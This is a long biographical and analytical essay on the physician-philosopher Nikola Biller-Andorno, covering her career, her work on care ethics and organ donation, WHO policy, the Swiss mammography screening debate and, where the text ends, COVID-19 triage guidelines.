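# Nikola Biller-Andorno: career and work in biomedical ethics

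## Training in medicine and philosophy, and work in Göttingen, Geneva and Berlin (1990–2005)

Nikola Biller-Andorno (born 1971) is a physician and philosopher who holds the chair of biomedical ethics at the University of Zurich and directs its Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. She has advised transplant patients in a hospital, written moral theory, worked on international policy at the World Health Organization (WHO) and run university institutes in two countries. According to her official University of Zurich profile, *Nikola Biller-Andorno*, her current research covers health systems, patients' experiences and artificial intelligence in medicine. Her methods have included conceptual argument, interviews, reviews of trials and guidelines, and in one case a controlled experiment.

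Biomedical ethics, or bioethics, is the study of what is right in medical care, health policy and research on living beings. Its questions include whether a surgeon may take a kidney from a healthy person, how much someone must know before joining a drug trial, and whether a health system should pay for a treatment that helps a little and costs a lot. Doctors have argued about their duties since antiquity, but Coleman, Bouësseau and Reis (2008), in *The contribution of ethics to public health*, date bioethics as a field to the years after the Second World War and count the Nazis' experiments on concentration camp prisoners among its causes. People come to the field from medicine, philosophy, law or theology, and Biller-Andorno trained in medicine and philosophy at the same time.

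### Two courses of study

She studied medicine at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg from 1990 to 1996. According to an older German-language curriculum vitae from the University of Zurich, she did clinical placements at McGill University in Montreal and spent parts of her final, practical year at Harvard, Geneva, Edinburgh and Oxford. She passed the German state examination and the first two parts of the US medical licensing examination.

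Her medical doctorate (1997) was in laboratory immunology and dealt with vaccination against Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. In a paper from the same year, on which she was the fourth of eight authors, the group tested three vaccine candidates made from OspA, a protein on the surface of the bacterium. The version with a fatty component attached strongly stimulated monocytes, a type of white blood cell, to release signalling molecules.

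Biller-Andorno trained in ethics at Hagen, Germany's distance-teaching university, where she studied philosophy from 1993, with psychology and sociology as further subjects, while still a medical student. Her 1996 master's thesis analysed and criticised the use of "person" as a moral criterion in debates about the human embryo. Arguments in these debates often have a simple form: persons have a right to life, a person is a being with certain features, and the embryo has or lacks those features. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on how "person" is defined. In a 2001 chapter, she discussed a related question about animals, namely whether animal ethics can do without "moral price tags".

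She stayed at Hagen for a doctorate in philosophy, again under Jan P. Beckmann, on whether the ethics of care is compatible with deontology. The older CV dates the degree to 2000, but other accounts give 2001. Hagen awarded the dissertation a prize in 2002.

### The ethics of care and deontology

Deontology is moral theory based on duties and principles that hold for everyone, and Immanuel Kant is its classic author. On this view, a doctor owes every patient the truth and respect for their decisions, whatever the doctor feels. The ethics of care starts from relationships and the needs of particular people.

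Care ethics grew out of a dispute in psychology, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes. Lawrence Kohlberg had described moral development as progress towards universal principles, and girls scored lower than boys in his studies. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with him at Harvard, objected that he had overlooked a second, equally mature way of thinking. In her best-known example, two children, Jake and Amy, consider whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. Jake ranks the right to life above the right to property and concludes that Heinz should steal it. Amy worries that Heinz will go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament, and she expects the druggist to help once someone explains the situation. Gilligan claimed that Amy understood the problem differently but just as well.

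The ethics of care seemed to suit medicine, because sick people depend on those who treat them and seldom choose the relationship. Sharpe (1992) questioned whether impartiality, universality and equality adequately describe the morality of medicine, and favoured an approach that responds to human need and to particular others. But the ethics of care is weak in places where deontology is strong. Nel Noddings, its other founder, rejected universal principles and at first held that people have only a lesser obligation towards distant others who cannot respond to their care. A hospital cannot run on that basis, because it has to treat strangers as well as the patients its nurses have come to like.

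The question of compatibility therefore has practical consequences, as living kidney donation shows. Suppose a woman offers a kidney to her brother. A deontologist would ask, as with any donor, whether she understands the risks, is capable of deciding and is deciding freely. She is an informed adult and says yes, so she passes. In a longer conversation it emerges that she has always been the one in the family to give way, and that she fears her parents will never forgive a refusal. A care ethicist will give great weight to these facts and to how brother and sister will live with his debt to her afterwards.

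If the doctors then turn her down as a donor for her own good, they override her stated wishes, and care conflicts with respect for her autonomy. If they use what they have learned to find out whether she is really agreeing freely, perhaps by giving her a way to withdraw without losing face, care helps meet a requirement of the principle of autonomy that the principle cannot meet alone. The two theories are compatible to the extent that cases follow the second pattern. The hard cases are those in which she fully understands the pressure and still insists that she wants to donate.

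Biller-Andorno later described how philosophers had treated care in her review of a book by the American philosopher Michael Slote, *Michael Slote (2007) The ethics of care and empathy* (Biller-Andorno, 2010). Some had tried to integrate care and justice, while others had tried to establish care as a theory of its own. The most common approach was to treat it as part of virtue ethics, the theory that starts from good character. She thought that care then gained the prestige of an ancient tradition but lost its distinctiveness, and that its one-sidedness went uncorrected because nobody made it confront a different kind of theory.

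That criticism explains why her own thesis set care against its most demanding opponent. The subtitle of her book *Gerechtigkeit und Fürsorge* ("Justice and Care", 2001) refers to the possibility of an "integrative" medical ethics, and at a conference in Lisbon the same year she spoke on the role of care and empathy within deontological medical ethics. In a 2002 article she asked whether care is a principle or a perspective. A principle of care would be weighed against others, such as autonomy and justice, whereas a perspective would affect how a doctor sees the case before any weighing starts. The kidney example fits the idea of care as a perspective better.

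In 2010, Biller-Andorno wrote that the debate over the ethics of care seemed almost to have petered out without leaving clear traces, and that a coherent treatment of the central questions of medical ethics from the standpoint of care was still missing. Her first judgment may have been too pessimistic, since Giovanni Maio, in a later chapter, counted the ethics of care among the most prominent alternatives to an ethics of abstract principles.

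### The Hastings Center, Yale and Harvard

While working on these questions, she spent several periods in the United States. In 1994 she held a stipend at the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in New York State, and she returned in April 1997 to give an invited talk on the role of an ethics of care in medicine. From March to September 1997 she was a visiting scholar in Yale's programme for humanities in medicine. During that stay she attended a summer institute at Dartmouth College on the ethical, legal and social implications of the Human Genome Project.

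From October 1997 to June 1998 she was a research fellow in pain management at Harvard Medical School, at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. In clinical research with colleagues there, she studied whether a chronic pain patient's initial readiness for change predicts completion of a cognitive-behavioural programme, which teaches people to manage pain by changing how they think and act. She also co-wrote a case discussion on contracts between doctors and patients over opioids for non-cancer pain.

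Biller-Andorno returned to the subject of pain in her work on ethics. At a conference in Davos in 2001, she presented chronic pain as an example of why clinical medicine needs a caring approach. It is a good example because a doctor who cannot remove a patient's pain has to rely on their relationship for much of the help that is still possible.

### Göttingen, 1998–2002

In June 1998 she became a research assistant in the department of ethics and history of medicine at the University of Göttingen, under Claudia Wiesemann. She was a deputy member of the university hospital's ethics committee. From 1999 to 2002 she also took part in joint consultations for transplant patients that combined ethics with psychosomatic medicine, which deals with the links between mental and bodily illness.

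*Resilience and quality of life in 161 living kidney donors before nephrectomy*, a paper by a different research group, describes one way to conduct such interviews. Two interviewers see the donor and recipient separately, so that each can speak about the relationship without the other present. They ask about life history, mental stability and what the donor knows about the operation. Later, both interviewers meet the pair and examine what donor and recipient expect of the transplant and of each other.

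Biller-Andorno's articles from these years are closely related to this work. *It's only love?* (2001), written with the psychosomatic physician Henning Schauenburg, discusses donors who have an emotional tie to the recipient. It describes vulnerabilities that may affect how voluntary the donor's decision is and suggests ways to evaluate and select donors. Laws against payment address the usual concern that strangers may donate for money, but not the pressure that comes from affection. She also worked with A. Wopfner on a series of interviews with recipients, whose moral conflicts after the operation are easy to overlook when attention is limited to consent beforehand.

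The University of Zurich's *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2011), a list of her publications and lectures, also includes a 2002 article on gender imbalance in living organ donation. The *British Medical Journal* covered it under the headline "More women than men become living organ donors". The imbalance raises a question of justice as well as autonomy. Even though each donor's consent may seem free, the pattern can still raise the suspicion that families more readily expect wives and mothers to donate.

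Biller-Andorno brought these themes together in her habilitation, the qualification after the doctorate that traditionally qualifies scholars for a professorship at German-speaking universities. Candidates must complete a second major piece of research, then lecture before the faculty and defend scholarly work in discussion. Those who succeed receive the *venia legendi*, the right to teach a subject independently. Biller-Andorno began the procedure in April 2001 with a thesis on autonomy, justice and care in transplantation medicine. Its stated aim was to put ethical principles in context by working out what they require in this branch of medicine.

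Her trial lecture in November 2001 was on evidence-based medicine, the practice of choosing treatments by systematic reference to research results. She had spoken on the subject in Hamburg a month earlier. In the abstract of that talk, *Medizinische Implikationen einer evidenzbasierten Gesundheitsversorgung* (Biller-Andorno, 2001), she argued that the growing influence of such evidence on bedside care and the use of scarce resources made it all the more important to take note of the objections. She listed ethical, conceptual, methodological, epistemological and practical objections.

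The last step before she received the right to teach medical ethics and the theory of medicine was a colloquium on Kant in June 2002. She had declined a junior professorship at Göttingen that March. She drew on the colloquium for *The contribution of Kantian moral theory to contemporary medical ethics* (2005), written with F. Heubel. They addressed the criticism that Kantian ethics neglects concrete situations and complex relationships, which is serious in medicine because staff and patients rarely meet as equals who are both autonomous and rational.

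### The World Health Organization, 2002–2004

In October 2002 she joined WHO's new ethics team in Geneva. WHO had launched its Ethics and Health Initiative that year, according to HHRI's *Ethics and Health at WHO*, an entry on a health and human rights information site. In July 2003 her unit became part of a department that also covered trade, human rights and health law. Capron (2003) set out the agenda in *Ethics and Health at the World Health Organization*. It included genetic screening, transplantation, trials in developing countries, access to essential drugs and the choice of which diseases to treat. The journal's page names only Alexander Capron as author, but Biller-Andorno's publication list includes her as co-author.

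The Commonwealth Fund, an American health-policy foundation, lists her topics as organ transplantation, the regulation of biobanks and the use of human subjects in research in its profile *Nikola Biller-Andorno*. Her role is clearest in transplantation. WHO's 1991 guiding principles favoured organs from dead donors and from living donors genetically related to the recipient, and ruled out commerce, but practice had since moved away from them. In *Human organ and tissue transplantation*, a May 2003 report to WHO's Executive Board, the secretariat estimated that living donors had supplied nearly half of all transplanted kidneys in 2000, and more than 80% in low- and medium-income countries. It warned of family pressure on donors and the exploitation of people who sold a kidney.

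The report names no author, but Biller-Andorno's CV says that she prepared reports for the Board in 2003 and 2004, and one sentence in the report closely resembles her Göttingen work. The abstract of *It's only love?* calls for careful choice of donors to avoid "not just medically, but also morally, questionable outcomes"; the Board report describes the outcomes to be avoided as unsatisfactory "not just medically but also psychologically". She therefore probably helped write the report, though a colleague could have borrowed the phrase from her article.

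The Board wanted a group of experts to advise on WHO's course, and the consultations culminated in a meeting in Madrid from 6 to 9 October 2003, with 37 participants according to WHO's *Transplantation d’organes et de tissus humains* (2003). Biller-Andorno spoke there on current ethical issues in organ transplantation. With Capron and L. Noël, she then edited the 51-page report of the meeting, WHO's *Ethics, access and safety in tissue and organ transplantation*. In January 2004 the Board adopted a draft resolution for the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. The Assembly's resolution that year asked the Director-General, among other things, to continue collecting worldwide data on the practice and safety of transplantation. WHO later reported that the 1991 principles, though not legally binding, had influenced legislation in more than 50 member states.

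She worked with Capron and Swiss colleagues on ethical rules that could apply across borders to biobanks, which store human samples and data for research. They presented the project in Reykjavik in August 2004, and the results, which drew on interviews with experts, appeared after she had left WHO. She also represented WHO at UNESCO meetings in Paris in 2003 on a draft declaration on human genetic data.

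Her publications on research with human subjects in these years came out of Göttingen collaborations and dealt mainly with pregnant women. In 2003 she and V. Wild argued that pregnant women should have special protection in drug research but should not be excluded from it. Exclusion spares the fetus the risks of a trial, but pregnant women still fall ill, and their doctors must then prescribe drugs that nobody has tested in pregnant patients.

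### The Charité in Berlin

In December 2004 she became professor at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, and director of its Institute for Ethics in Medicine. Several of her Göttingen projects were published while she was there, including a medical ethics textbook for medical students, written with Wiesemann and others, and a volume on the ethics of evidence-based practice that she edited with three colleagues. She also wrote an article with Göttingen colleagues on how paying hospitals a flat rate per case might change patient care, a subject she later studied for years in Switzerland. In October 2005 she moved to the chair of biomedical ethics in Zurich.

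## The Zurich institute, fellowships, public offices and honours since 2005

### The institute in Zurich

According to the University of Zurich's *Biomedical Ethics*, the university created its chair of biomedical ethics in 2005 because of a growing need for teaching, research and advice in the field. Biller-Andorno took up the chair that year. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics formed around it in 2007, and she has directed the institute since January of that year. Some biographies, including WHO's *Professor Nikola Biller-Andorno*, date her directorship from 2005.

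Her first large task, in 2006, was to develop clinical ethics at the University Hospital Zurich. Clinical ethics deals with decisions about individual patients, such as whether to keep an unconscious woman on a ventilator when her son wants the doctors to continue and her daughter is sure she would have refused. An ethics consultation brings the family and staff together, establishes what is known about the patient's wishes and recommends a course of action, but the doctors remain responsible for the treatment. According to a University of Zurich timeline, these services became fully operational in 2008. They cover the whole hospital, while her similar work in Göttingen was with transplant patients. Biller-Andorno has been vice-president of the hospital's clinical ethics committee since 2009.

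In 2009 the institute and the Faculty of Law started a doctoral programme in biomedical ethics and law, which she co-directs. Questions such as organ donation require both subjects, because the rules must be morally defensible and precise enough for courts to apply.

WHO designated the institute a Collaborating Centre for Bioethics in April 2009, five years after Biller-Andorno left WHO's ethics team. According to the University of Zurich's *WHO Collaborating Centre for Bioethics*, the institute was to help WHO develop teaching materials and take part in its consultations. It was also to train researchers and members of ethics review committees, particularly in Eastern Europe, and set up an exchange programme for interns and doctoral students from developing countries. The training may matter most in practice, because ethics review committees decide whether studies on human beings may go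 ahead. A few well-trained members can therefore affect the treatment of many research participants.

WHO's bioethics centres also work together in a global network. Under WHO's *Terms of Reference*, the network supports the organisation's ethics unit in Geneva and helps countries recognise and deal with ethical problems in public health. Biller-Andorno became the network's president in 2022, and its members met in Zurich that July.

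The institute took its present name in 2014, when the chair of medical history joined it. It belongs to the Medical Faculty and to the university's interdepartmental Centre for Ethics. According to the University of Zurich's *About IBME*, its field extends to the historical, social and policy sides of health care, and its staff come from medicine, philosophy, law, history and the social sciences.

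### President of the International Association of Bioethics

Biller-Andorno was president of the International Association of Bioethics (IAB) from 2009 to 2011. In her *IAB presidential address* (Biller-Andorno, 2011), she asked how well equipped bioethicists were to contribute anything meaningful in a globalised world. The two prominent challenges she saw were fundamentalism in its different forms and a focus on economic growth that neglects equity and sustainability.

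After discussing what holds the field back, she drew on four bodies of thought. Two were the ethics of care, the subject of her philosophy thesis, and Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which is a way of judging a society by what its members are actually able to do and be. The others were cosmopolitanism, the view that every human being counts equally wherever they live, and pragmatism, the view that ideas should be tested by their practical consequences. From these she outlined a perspective that concentrates on the preconditions for flourishing human relationships.

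The recruitment of nurses from poor countries shows the difference such a perspective could make. In purely economic terms, it can look good for everyone, since the nurses earn more and send money home, and hospitals in the rich country fill their vacancies. Someone who starts from relationships will also ask about the children the nurses leave behind, the patients on their old wards, and whether the nurses could have afforded to stay. Cosmopolitanism gives those patients the same weight as patients in the rich country, whereas early care ethics could treat them as distant strangers.

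I doubt, though, that the perspective helps much against fundamentalism. People disagree about which relationships flourish, and a religious fundamentalist may think that a marriage flourishes when the wife obeys. A defender of the capability approach can reply that she must be able to live differently if she wants to. But that reply assumes her equal standing, which the fundamentalist denies.

### Harvard, 2012–2014

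Biller-Andorno spent 2012–13 in the United States as a Harkness fellow. According to the Commonwealth Fund (2018), the fellowship allows mid-career researchers, clinicians, managers, policymakers and journalists from abroad to study health care reforms with American experts for up to twelve months. Her placement was at the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Her mentors were its executive editor, Gregory Curfman, and Thomas Lee, a professor of medicine who ran the network of Partners HealthCare, a large hospital group.

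Her project, "A Tiger with Teeth", dealt with the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, and in particular accountable care organisations. These are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost and quality of care for a defined set of patients. If they spend less than a target and meet quality standards, they can keep part of the savings.

A group can save money in ways that are good for patients, such as not repeating a scan another clinic did last week. It can also save money by sending a frail patient home too early, or by making itself unattractive to people with expensive illnesses. Both look the same in the accounts. Quality indicators should distinguish them, but an indicator such as the share of diabetic patients with a recent blood test will not show that the sickest patients have gone elsewhere.

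According to the Commonwealth Fund profile, Biller-Andorno asked whether incentives for efficiency can compromise patient-centred care and fair access, whether existing performance indicators address ethical concerns about quality and fairness, and how such concerns could become part of performance measurement. She planned to rely mainly on the literature, supplemented by interviews with health policy experts, economists, managers and ethicists, and to study a selection of the organisations in more detail.

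The third question is the most ambitious. If payment depends on a score that includes fairness, managers have a financial reason to be fair, which an appeal to conscience does not give them. But they may work on the score and neglect whatever it leaves out. A hospital could, for instance, raise its patient satisfaction figures by improving the food.

She was also a visiting professor at Harvard from 2012 to 2014 and a network fellow at its Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics in 2013–14. The centre addresses practical ethical questions in fields from business to democratic institutions (Edmond J. Safra Foundation, *Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard University*, 2022). A short CV at the Council of Europe lists no project for this second fellowship. According to her University of Zurich profile, she worked during her two years at Harvard on ethical issues where health care management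 and economics meet.

Biller-Andorno obtained a master's degree in health business administration in 2018 from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, where she had studied medicine. She published articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014, 2015 and 2019.

### The Collegium Helveticum, 2016–2020

The Collegium Helveticum is the joint institute for advanced studies of ETH Zurich, the University of Zurich and the Zurich University of the Arts. Biller-Andorno was a fellow there from October 2016 to the end of 2020, according to the University of Zurich's *Nikola Biller-Andorno appointed Collegium Helveticum Fellow*. She did not direct it. The institute's *Fellowperiode 2016–2020 Digital Societies* (2021) does not list her among its heads from 1997 to 2020, and *Collegium Helveticum*, an entry on the website of NetIAS, a European network of such institutes, gives Sebastian Bonhoeffer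 as director.

The seven fellows kept their university chairs and, for four years, had a fifth of their working hours free for research at the Collegium. They had to work across disciplines on a common theme, "Digital Societies". Biller-Andorno's colleagues included two historians, an economist, a computer scientist and an artist.

With Mike Martin, a psychologist of ageing, she led a project on digital support for decisions in health care. They started from the view that, although doctors and officials call for empowered, engaged patients, care is fragmented and short of time, and often overlooks or misreads what patients value. Many patients also lack suitable information and help relating it to their own lives.

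Prenatal testing, the subject of one of the project's workshops in 2019, is an example. A couple needs to know how often a test gives a wrong result. They may also want to know what it is like to bring up a child with the condition, which they cannot learn from an error rate. The project therefore explored other patients' stories alongside machine learning. Biller-Andorno also worked with game designers and illustrators on "serious moral games" meant to help patients reach a decision.

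Another part of the project dealt with everyday behaviour. Software would build a vocabulary of a person's activities from detailed measurements of what they did and where, and infer, largely automatically, when they were making decisions. People could then see how often and in what circumstances they made decisions. The team designed individual data accounts to keep such use within the rules. Under the model Martin described in an interview in the Collegium Helveticum report, the measuring device and the data belong to the person, and a scientist has to ask for a copy.

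This is more respectful than the usual arrangement, but it depends on people understanding what they share. Renate Schubert, the economist among the fellows, found in her own project that people's knowledge of data use and data protection was consistently low. An account holder who does not know what a record of daily movements can reveal is in a poor position to decide whether to share it with a scientist who asks.

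Biller-Andorno also worked with the computer scientist Petros Koumoutsakos on preference prediction, which uses an algorithm to estimate what treatment a patient would choose. They planned to develop an algorithm with clinicians and computer scientists and use it at the University Hospital. She said that without partners from practice, medical ethics could contribute little beyond commonplaces. She gave the example of care for frail people, where robots, cameras and smart pillboxes can give someone more independence but can also be used for surveillance and reduce human contact. She thought ethicists could best study this with the developers and future users.

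Schubert also warned that researchers should not let any one group of partners capture them, which applies to ethicists as much as to economists. An ethicist who helps build a tool understands it better than an outside critic, but also has a stake in its success.

The fellows also had public duties. In 2018 Biller-Andorno introduced a production of *Heart of a Dog* at the Schauspielhaus, Zurich's main theatre. The play is based on a story by Mikhail Bulgakov about a surgeon who transplants human glands into a stray dog and regrets the result. The subject suited Biller-Andorno, who had written her habilitation on transplantation.

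### Advisory and governing offices

From 2021 to 2025 Biller-Andorno was vice dean for innovation and digitalization at Zurich's Medical Faculty, which trains many of the doctors who will have to use the tools she had been studying.

Her work for the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, probably gave her more direct influence. In 2020 she joined its National Research Council, which assesses proposals and decides on grants. She sat in the division for research programmes and became its vice-president in 2022. Since 2024 she has belonged to the Foundation Council, which is above the Research Council and sets strategy but does not judge individual applications.

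Biller-Andorno has been a member of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies since 2022. This independent group gives the European Commission non-binding advice on the ethics of new technologies. Since she joined, it has issued a statement on values in crisis management (2022) and an opinion on democracy in the digital age (2023). The members publish these texts jointly, so outsiders cannot identify her individual contributions.

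WHO also appointed her to an expert group on the ethics of "social listening", in which health authorities follow public conversations, often online, to learn what people are asking and which false claims are spreading. This can help authorities answer fears about a vaccine early, but it also means the state reads what citizens write. She was an ethics expert for the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, sat on ETH Zurich's research ethics committee and advised the Swiss Medical Board.

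Several of these posts have ended, though older biographies still list some of them as current. Her University of Zurich profile, which postdates the vice deanship, lists the chair and the directorship, the doctoral programme, the hospital's ethics committee, the Foundation Council and the European Group on Ethics. She has also been a member of the senate of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences since 2009, and she sits on the University of Geneva's strategic advisory council for a term from 2025 to 2029. She presides over the board of the Health Compass foundation and co-directs a forum for medical humanities with the University of St. Gallen.

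### Honours

Her earliest academic honour dates from her time in Göttingen, when she joined the Junge Akademie, an academy for young scholars in Germany. She was a member from 2001 to 2006.

In 2021, Biller-Andorno became one of 24 new fellows of the Hastings Center, twenty-seven years after her first stay there. The center's announcement, *Hastings Center Welcomes 24 New Fellows*, describes the fellows as a group of more than 200 people whose work has informed scholarship and public understanding of ethical issues in health, science and technology. She also became a senior fellow of the Commonwealth Fund that year.

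The other two awards were for particular lines of research. In 2024 she received the prize of the Dr. Margrit Egnér Foundation for work on patient autonomy and psychiatric advance directives, in which people who are well state which treatments they would accept or refuse in a future crisis. For example, a man with bipolar disorder might write that doctors should give him a certain drug during his next manic episode even if he protests. If he then protests, his doctors must decide whether respecting his autonomy means following what he wrote or what he is saying now. The answer depends largely on whether he is still capable of making the decision.

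In 2025, Biller-Andorno shared the International Geneva Award of the Swiss Network for International Studies (SNIS) with her Zurich colleagues Giovanni Spitale and Federico Germani for work on how artificial intelligence can both inform and mislead the public.

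## Health policy and patient care: reviews of evidence and patients' own accounts

In April 2014, while studying the economics of health care at Harvard, Biller-Andorno published a short article, *Abolishing Mammography Screening Programs?*, with the epidemiologist Peter Jüni. They explained why a Swiss panel on which both had sat advised against mammography programmes, which invite healthy women to have their breasts X-rayed for early signs of cancer. Cancer organisations and radiologists protested against the article.

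The panel belonged to the Swiss Medical Board, which assessed the benefits, harms and costs of medical procedures. Its sponsors included the cantonal health ministers and the Swiss Medical Association. The other five experts were a pharmacologist, a surgeon, a nurse scientist, a lawyer and a health economist. Office staff drafted the panel's report and the experts discussed it in four workshops, so the article reflects Biller-Andorno's own views better than the report does.

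In February 2014 the Board recommended that cantons start no new screening programmes and set a time limit on existing ones. It also called for quality checks on all mammography screening and for doctors to explain the benefits and harms to women beforehand. It did not object to mammography for women with a lump or a high risk of cancer, and it did not propose to stop "opportunistic" screening, which a woman without symptoms arranges with her own doctor.

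### Deaths avoided, false alarms and overdiagnosis

Biller-Andorno and Jüni first noted that the screening trials were old. The first had started more than 50 years earlier and the last in 1991, before modern treatment was available. If doctors can now cure many tumours even when they find them later, screening prevents fewer deaths.

Taken at face value, the trials showed that screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by about 20%, or about one death for every 1,000 women screened. If five women in 1,000 would otherwise die of breast cancer over the period, a 20% reduction means four would die.

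The authors compared that one prevented death with the harms of screening, using figures for American women screened every year for ten years from the age of 50. For each death prevented, 490 to 670 women have a false alarm and a repeat examination, and 70 to 100 have an unnecessary biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing. Another 3 to 14 women are overdiagnosed, meaning they receive a diagnosis of a cancer that would never have harmed them. Because doctors cannot tell which cancers are harmless, these women may have surgery, radiotherapy or chemotherapy they do not need.

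The last of these figures matters most, since most women would accept a second X-ray to avoid a death from cancer but might hesitate over several needless operations. The authors expected a Canadian trial to provide a reliable estimate. After 25 years, 106 of the 484 cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed. That is 21.9%, which is the figure a woman needs if screening has just found her cancer. A woman deciding whether to be screened needs the share of all 44,925 women in the screening group who were overdiagnosed, which is about 2.4 in 1,000.

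They also cited a review of ten trials with more than 600,000 women, which found no evidence that screening reduces deaths from all causes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because even very large trials can miss a small change in total deaths. Breast cancer causes 4.4% of women's deaths in Switzerland, according to the Swiss Medical Board's *Systematisches Mammographie-Screening* (2013), so cutting breast cancer deaths by a fifth would lower women's total deaths by less than 1%.

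Women expected a far larger benefit than any of these estimates. In a survey of 1,003 American women, 71.5% believed that mammography at least halves the risk of dying from breast cancer, and 72.1% thought it prevents at least 80 deaths per 1,000 women invited. Swiss women were similarly optimistic. Biller-Andorno and Jüni asked how women could make an informed decision if they overestimated the benefit so grossly.

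That is a strong argument for better information but a weaker one for ending the programmes, because an invitation letter can also give every woman the correct figures. The paper's main ethical argument was that a public health programme is "hard to justify" unless it clearly does more good than harm, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to run it. This is plausible because the state is approaching healthy people who have not asked for help.

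### The replies

Some Swiss critics called the Board's conclusions unethical. The Swiss Medical Board (2014) noted in its press release that its sponsors did not necessarily share the panel's view. In the United States, two radiologists' organisations condemned the article and the journal's decision to publish it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Swiss Medical Board*.

The Swiss Cancer League (Krebsliga, 2014) also estimated that screening prevents one death per 1,000 participants, but it concluded that the benefits outweigh the harms. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how much weight to give false alarms and needless operations compared with a life saved. Lebeau and Katalinic (2014), scientific advisers to the German screening programme, accused the Board of giving more weight to recalls and biopsies than to the lives saved.

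Readers can test this charge using a calculation in the Board's report. It uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as less. The Board compared 10,000 women who are screened with 10,000 who are not, over 13 years. Screening prevents 16 deaths, leads to treatment for 35 additional women and gives 1,025 women a false alarm. On the Board's assumptions, the lives saved add about 71 QALYs, while the additional treatment takes away about 21 and distress after false alarms about 51. This leaves a net loss of 1.4 QALYs, which is practically zero.

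The Board assumed that a false alarm reduces a woman's quality of life by a tenth for six months, and estimated on that basis that screening caused a net loss of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). When it shortened the period to two months, it estimated a net gain of about 33 QALYs, at a cost of roughly 248,000 Swiss francs each.

Swiss Cancer Screening's *Schlussfolgerungen widersprechen internationalem Konsens und verunsichern die Frauen* (2014) raises a more serious objection, that 13 years is too short. The association represents the programmes and so has a stake in them. In the Board's model, a woman who dies of breast cancer dies after nine and a half years, so the model counts only three and a half extra years for a woman saved by screening, even if she lives to 85. If the 16 women lived another ten years in nearly full health, that would add about 150 QALYs, far more than the longer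 after-effects of unnecessary treatment would subtract.

The Board's calculation is a poor basis for ending a screening programme because it leaves out most of the life the programme saves. The Board could reply that it had no trial data for a longer period, and that its other assumptions favoured screening. It used the trials' 20% reduction in deaths, although it thought about 10% was more realistic today. It also modelled only three rounds of screening, while noting that Swiss programmes involve about ten, which would increase the costs.

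Lee, in *Swiss Medical Board Recommendation to End Mammography Screening a Disturbing Proposal*, objected that one death avoided per 1,000 means thousands avoided in a country the size of the United States. This is true but less convincing as an argument, because the number of needless operations grows in the same proportion.

The best reply came from Beat Thürlimann, a breast cancer specialist whom the Board had consulted. In Rosenfluh's *«Wir führen in der Schweiz eine Scheindebatte»* (2015), he called the dispute a sham debate because the real choice is between organised screening and "wild" screening on a doctor's prescription. At least three quarters of Swiss women aged 50 or older had already had a mammogram, and the Board admitted that a Switzerland without screening was unrealistic. False alarms and overdiagnosis also happen outside the programmes, where nobody counts them. At least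 two radiologists read every image taken in the programmes.

Ending programmes would also affect women unequally. According to the federal health office (BAG), compulsory basic insurance pays for screening only within a cantonal programme. Without a programme, women who can't afford a mammogram may go without, while well-off women can still buy one. In the Board's defence, a woman who sees her doctor has asked for the test and can discuss it, whereas she may take an official invitation as advice to attend.

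### Screening in 2025 and 2026

Swiss policy has gone against the Board's advice. In 2014, 11 of the 26 cantons had programmes. By June 2026, 16 had them and seven more planned to, according to SRF's *Schweizer Brustkrebs-Vorsorge*. Zurich, where Biller-Andorno works, was one of the three cantons with neither a programme nor plans for one, though politicians there were calling for it. Lucerne was about to start inviting women aged 50 to 74. Its health minister thought earlier governments might have held back because of studies that cast doubt on the benefit.

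Financial pressure may now threaten the programmes more than doubts about the evidence do. Thurgau was considering closing its programme to save about 670,000 francs a year. The Cancer League warned in *TARDOC-Einführung darf Früherkennungsprogramme nicht gefährden* (Krebsliga, 2025) that lower payments from 2026 could endanger programmes across the country. Germany, by contrast, decided to extend insured screening to women from the age of 45, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported in *Mammografie-Screening künftig ab 45 Jahren Kassenleistung* (2026).

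The evidence has also moved in favour of screening. A German federal evaluation found that the country's programme clearly lowers deaths from breast cancer, according to Gesund.at's *Mammografiescreening verringert Brustkrebssterblichkeit* (2025). The finding partly answers Biller-Andorno and Jüni's question about whether screening still helps now that treatment has improved, although such an evaluation cannot rule out the effects of other differences between women who attend and women who do not. Balzer (2026), writing for a German network for evidence-based medicine, reported less agreement about what the result means for the current balance of benefit and harm.

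Faßnacht-Lee (2026) reported in *Mammografie* that a new analysis of eight randomised trials suggests overdiagnosis may account for less than 5% of cases. Earlier estimates ranged from almost zero to 50%, partly because researchers divide by different totals. The Board's report had put it at about 10% of all cancers in the women invited, while the article's 21.9% was a share of only the cancers found by screening. If the new estimate holds up, the most serious harm the authors listed is much smaller than they feared.

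Swiss data are less conclusive. A 2024 study found larger tumours at diagnosis in cantons without screening programmes, according to The Swiss Times' *FDP National Councillor Balmer criticizes breast cancer screening*. But screening lowers the average tumour size even if some of the small tumours it detects are harmless, so this finding does not show that screening reduces deaths. The Board had found that between the late 1980s and the late 2000s, breast cancer deaths fell by 35% in German-speaking Switzerland and by 37% in the French- and Italian-speaking regions, where programmes were more common.

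The demand for honest figures has lasted better than the case for closing screening programmes. A woman can reasonably decline an invitation even if the programme does more good than harm overall, because she may fear needless treatment more than other women do.

### Triage in the pandemic

In spring 2020, doctors feared that they would have more COVID-19 patients than ventilators and would need triage, which means deciding who is treated first, or at all. Joebges and Biller-Andorno (2020), in *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage*, compared guidelines from Italy, Switzerland, Austria, Germany, the United Kingdom and Belgium. They included only European guidelines available in English or German.

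All six guidelines applied the same criteria to patients with and without COVID-19. They gave priority according to prognosis, so that the available beds would save as many people as possible, and none favoured a lottery or "first come, first served". They required doctors to follow the patient's wishes about treatment and to review decisions regularly, but allowed them to stop futile treatment even against the patient's will.

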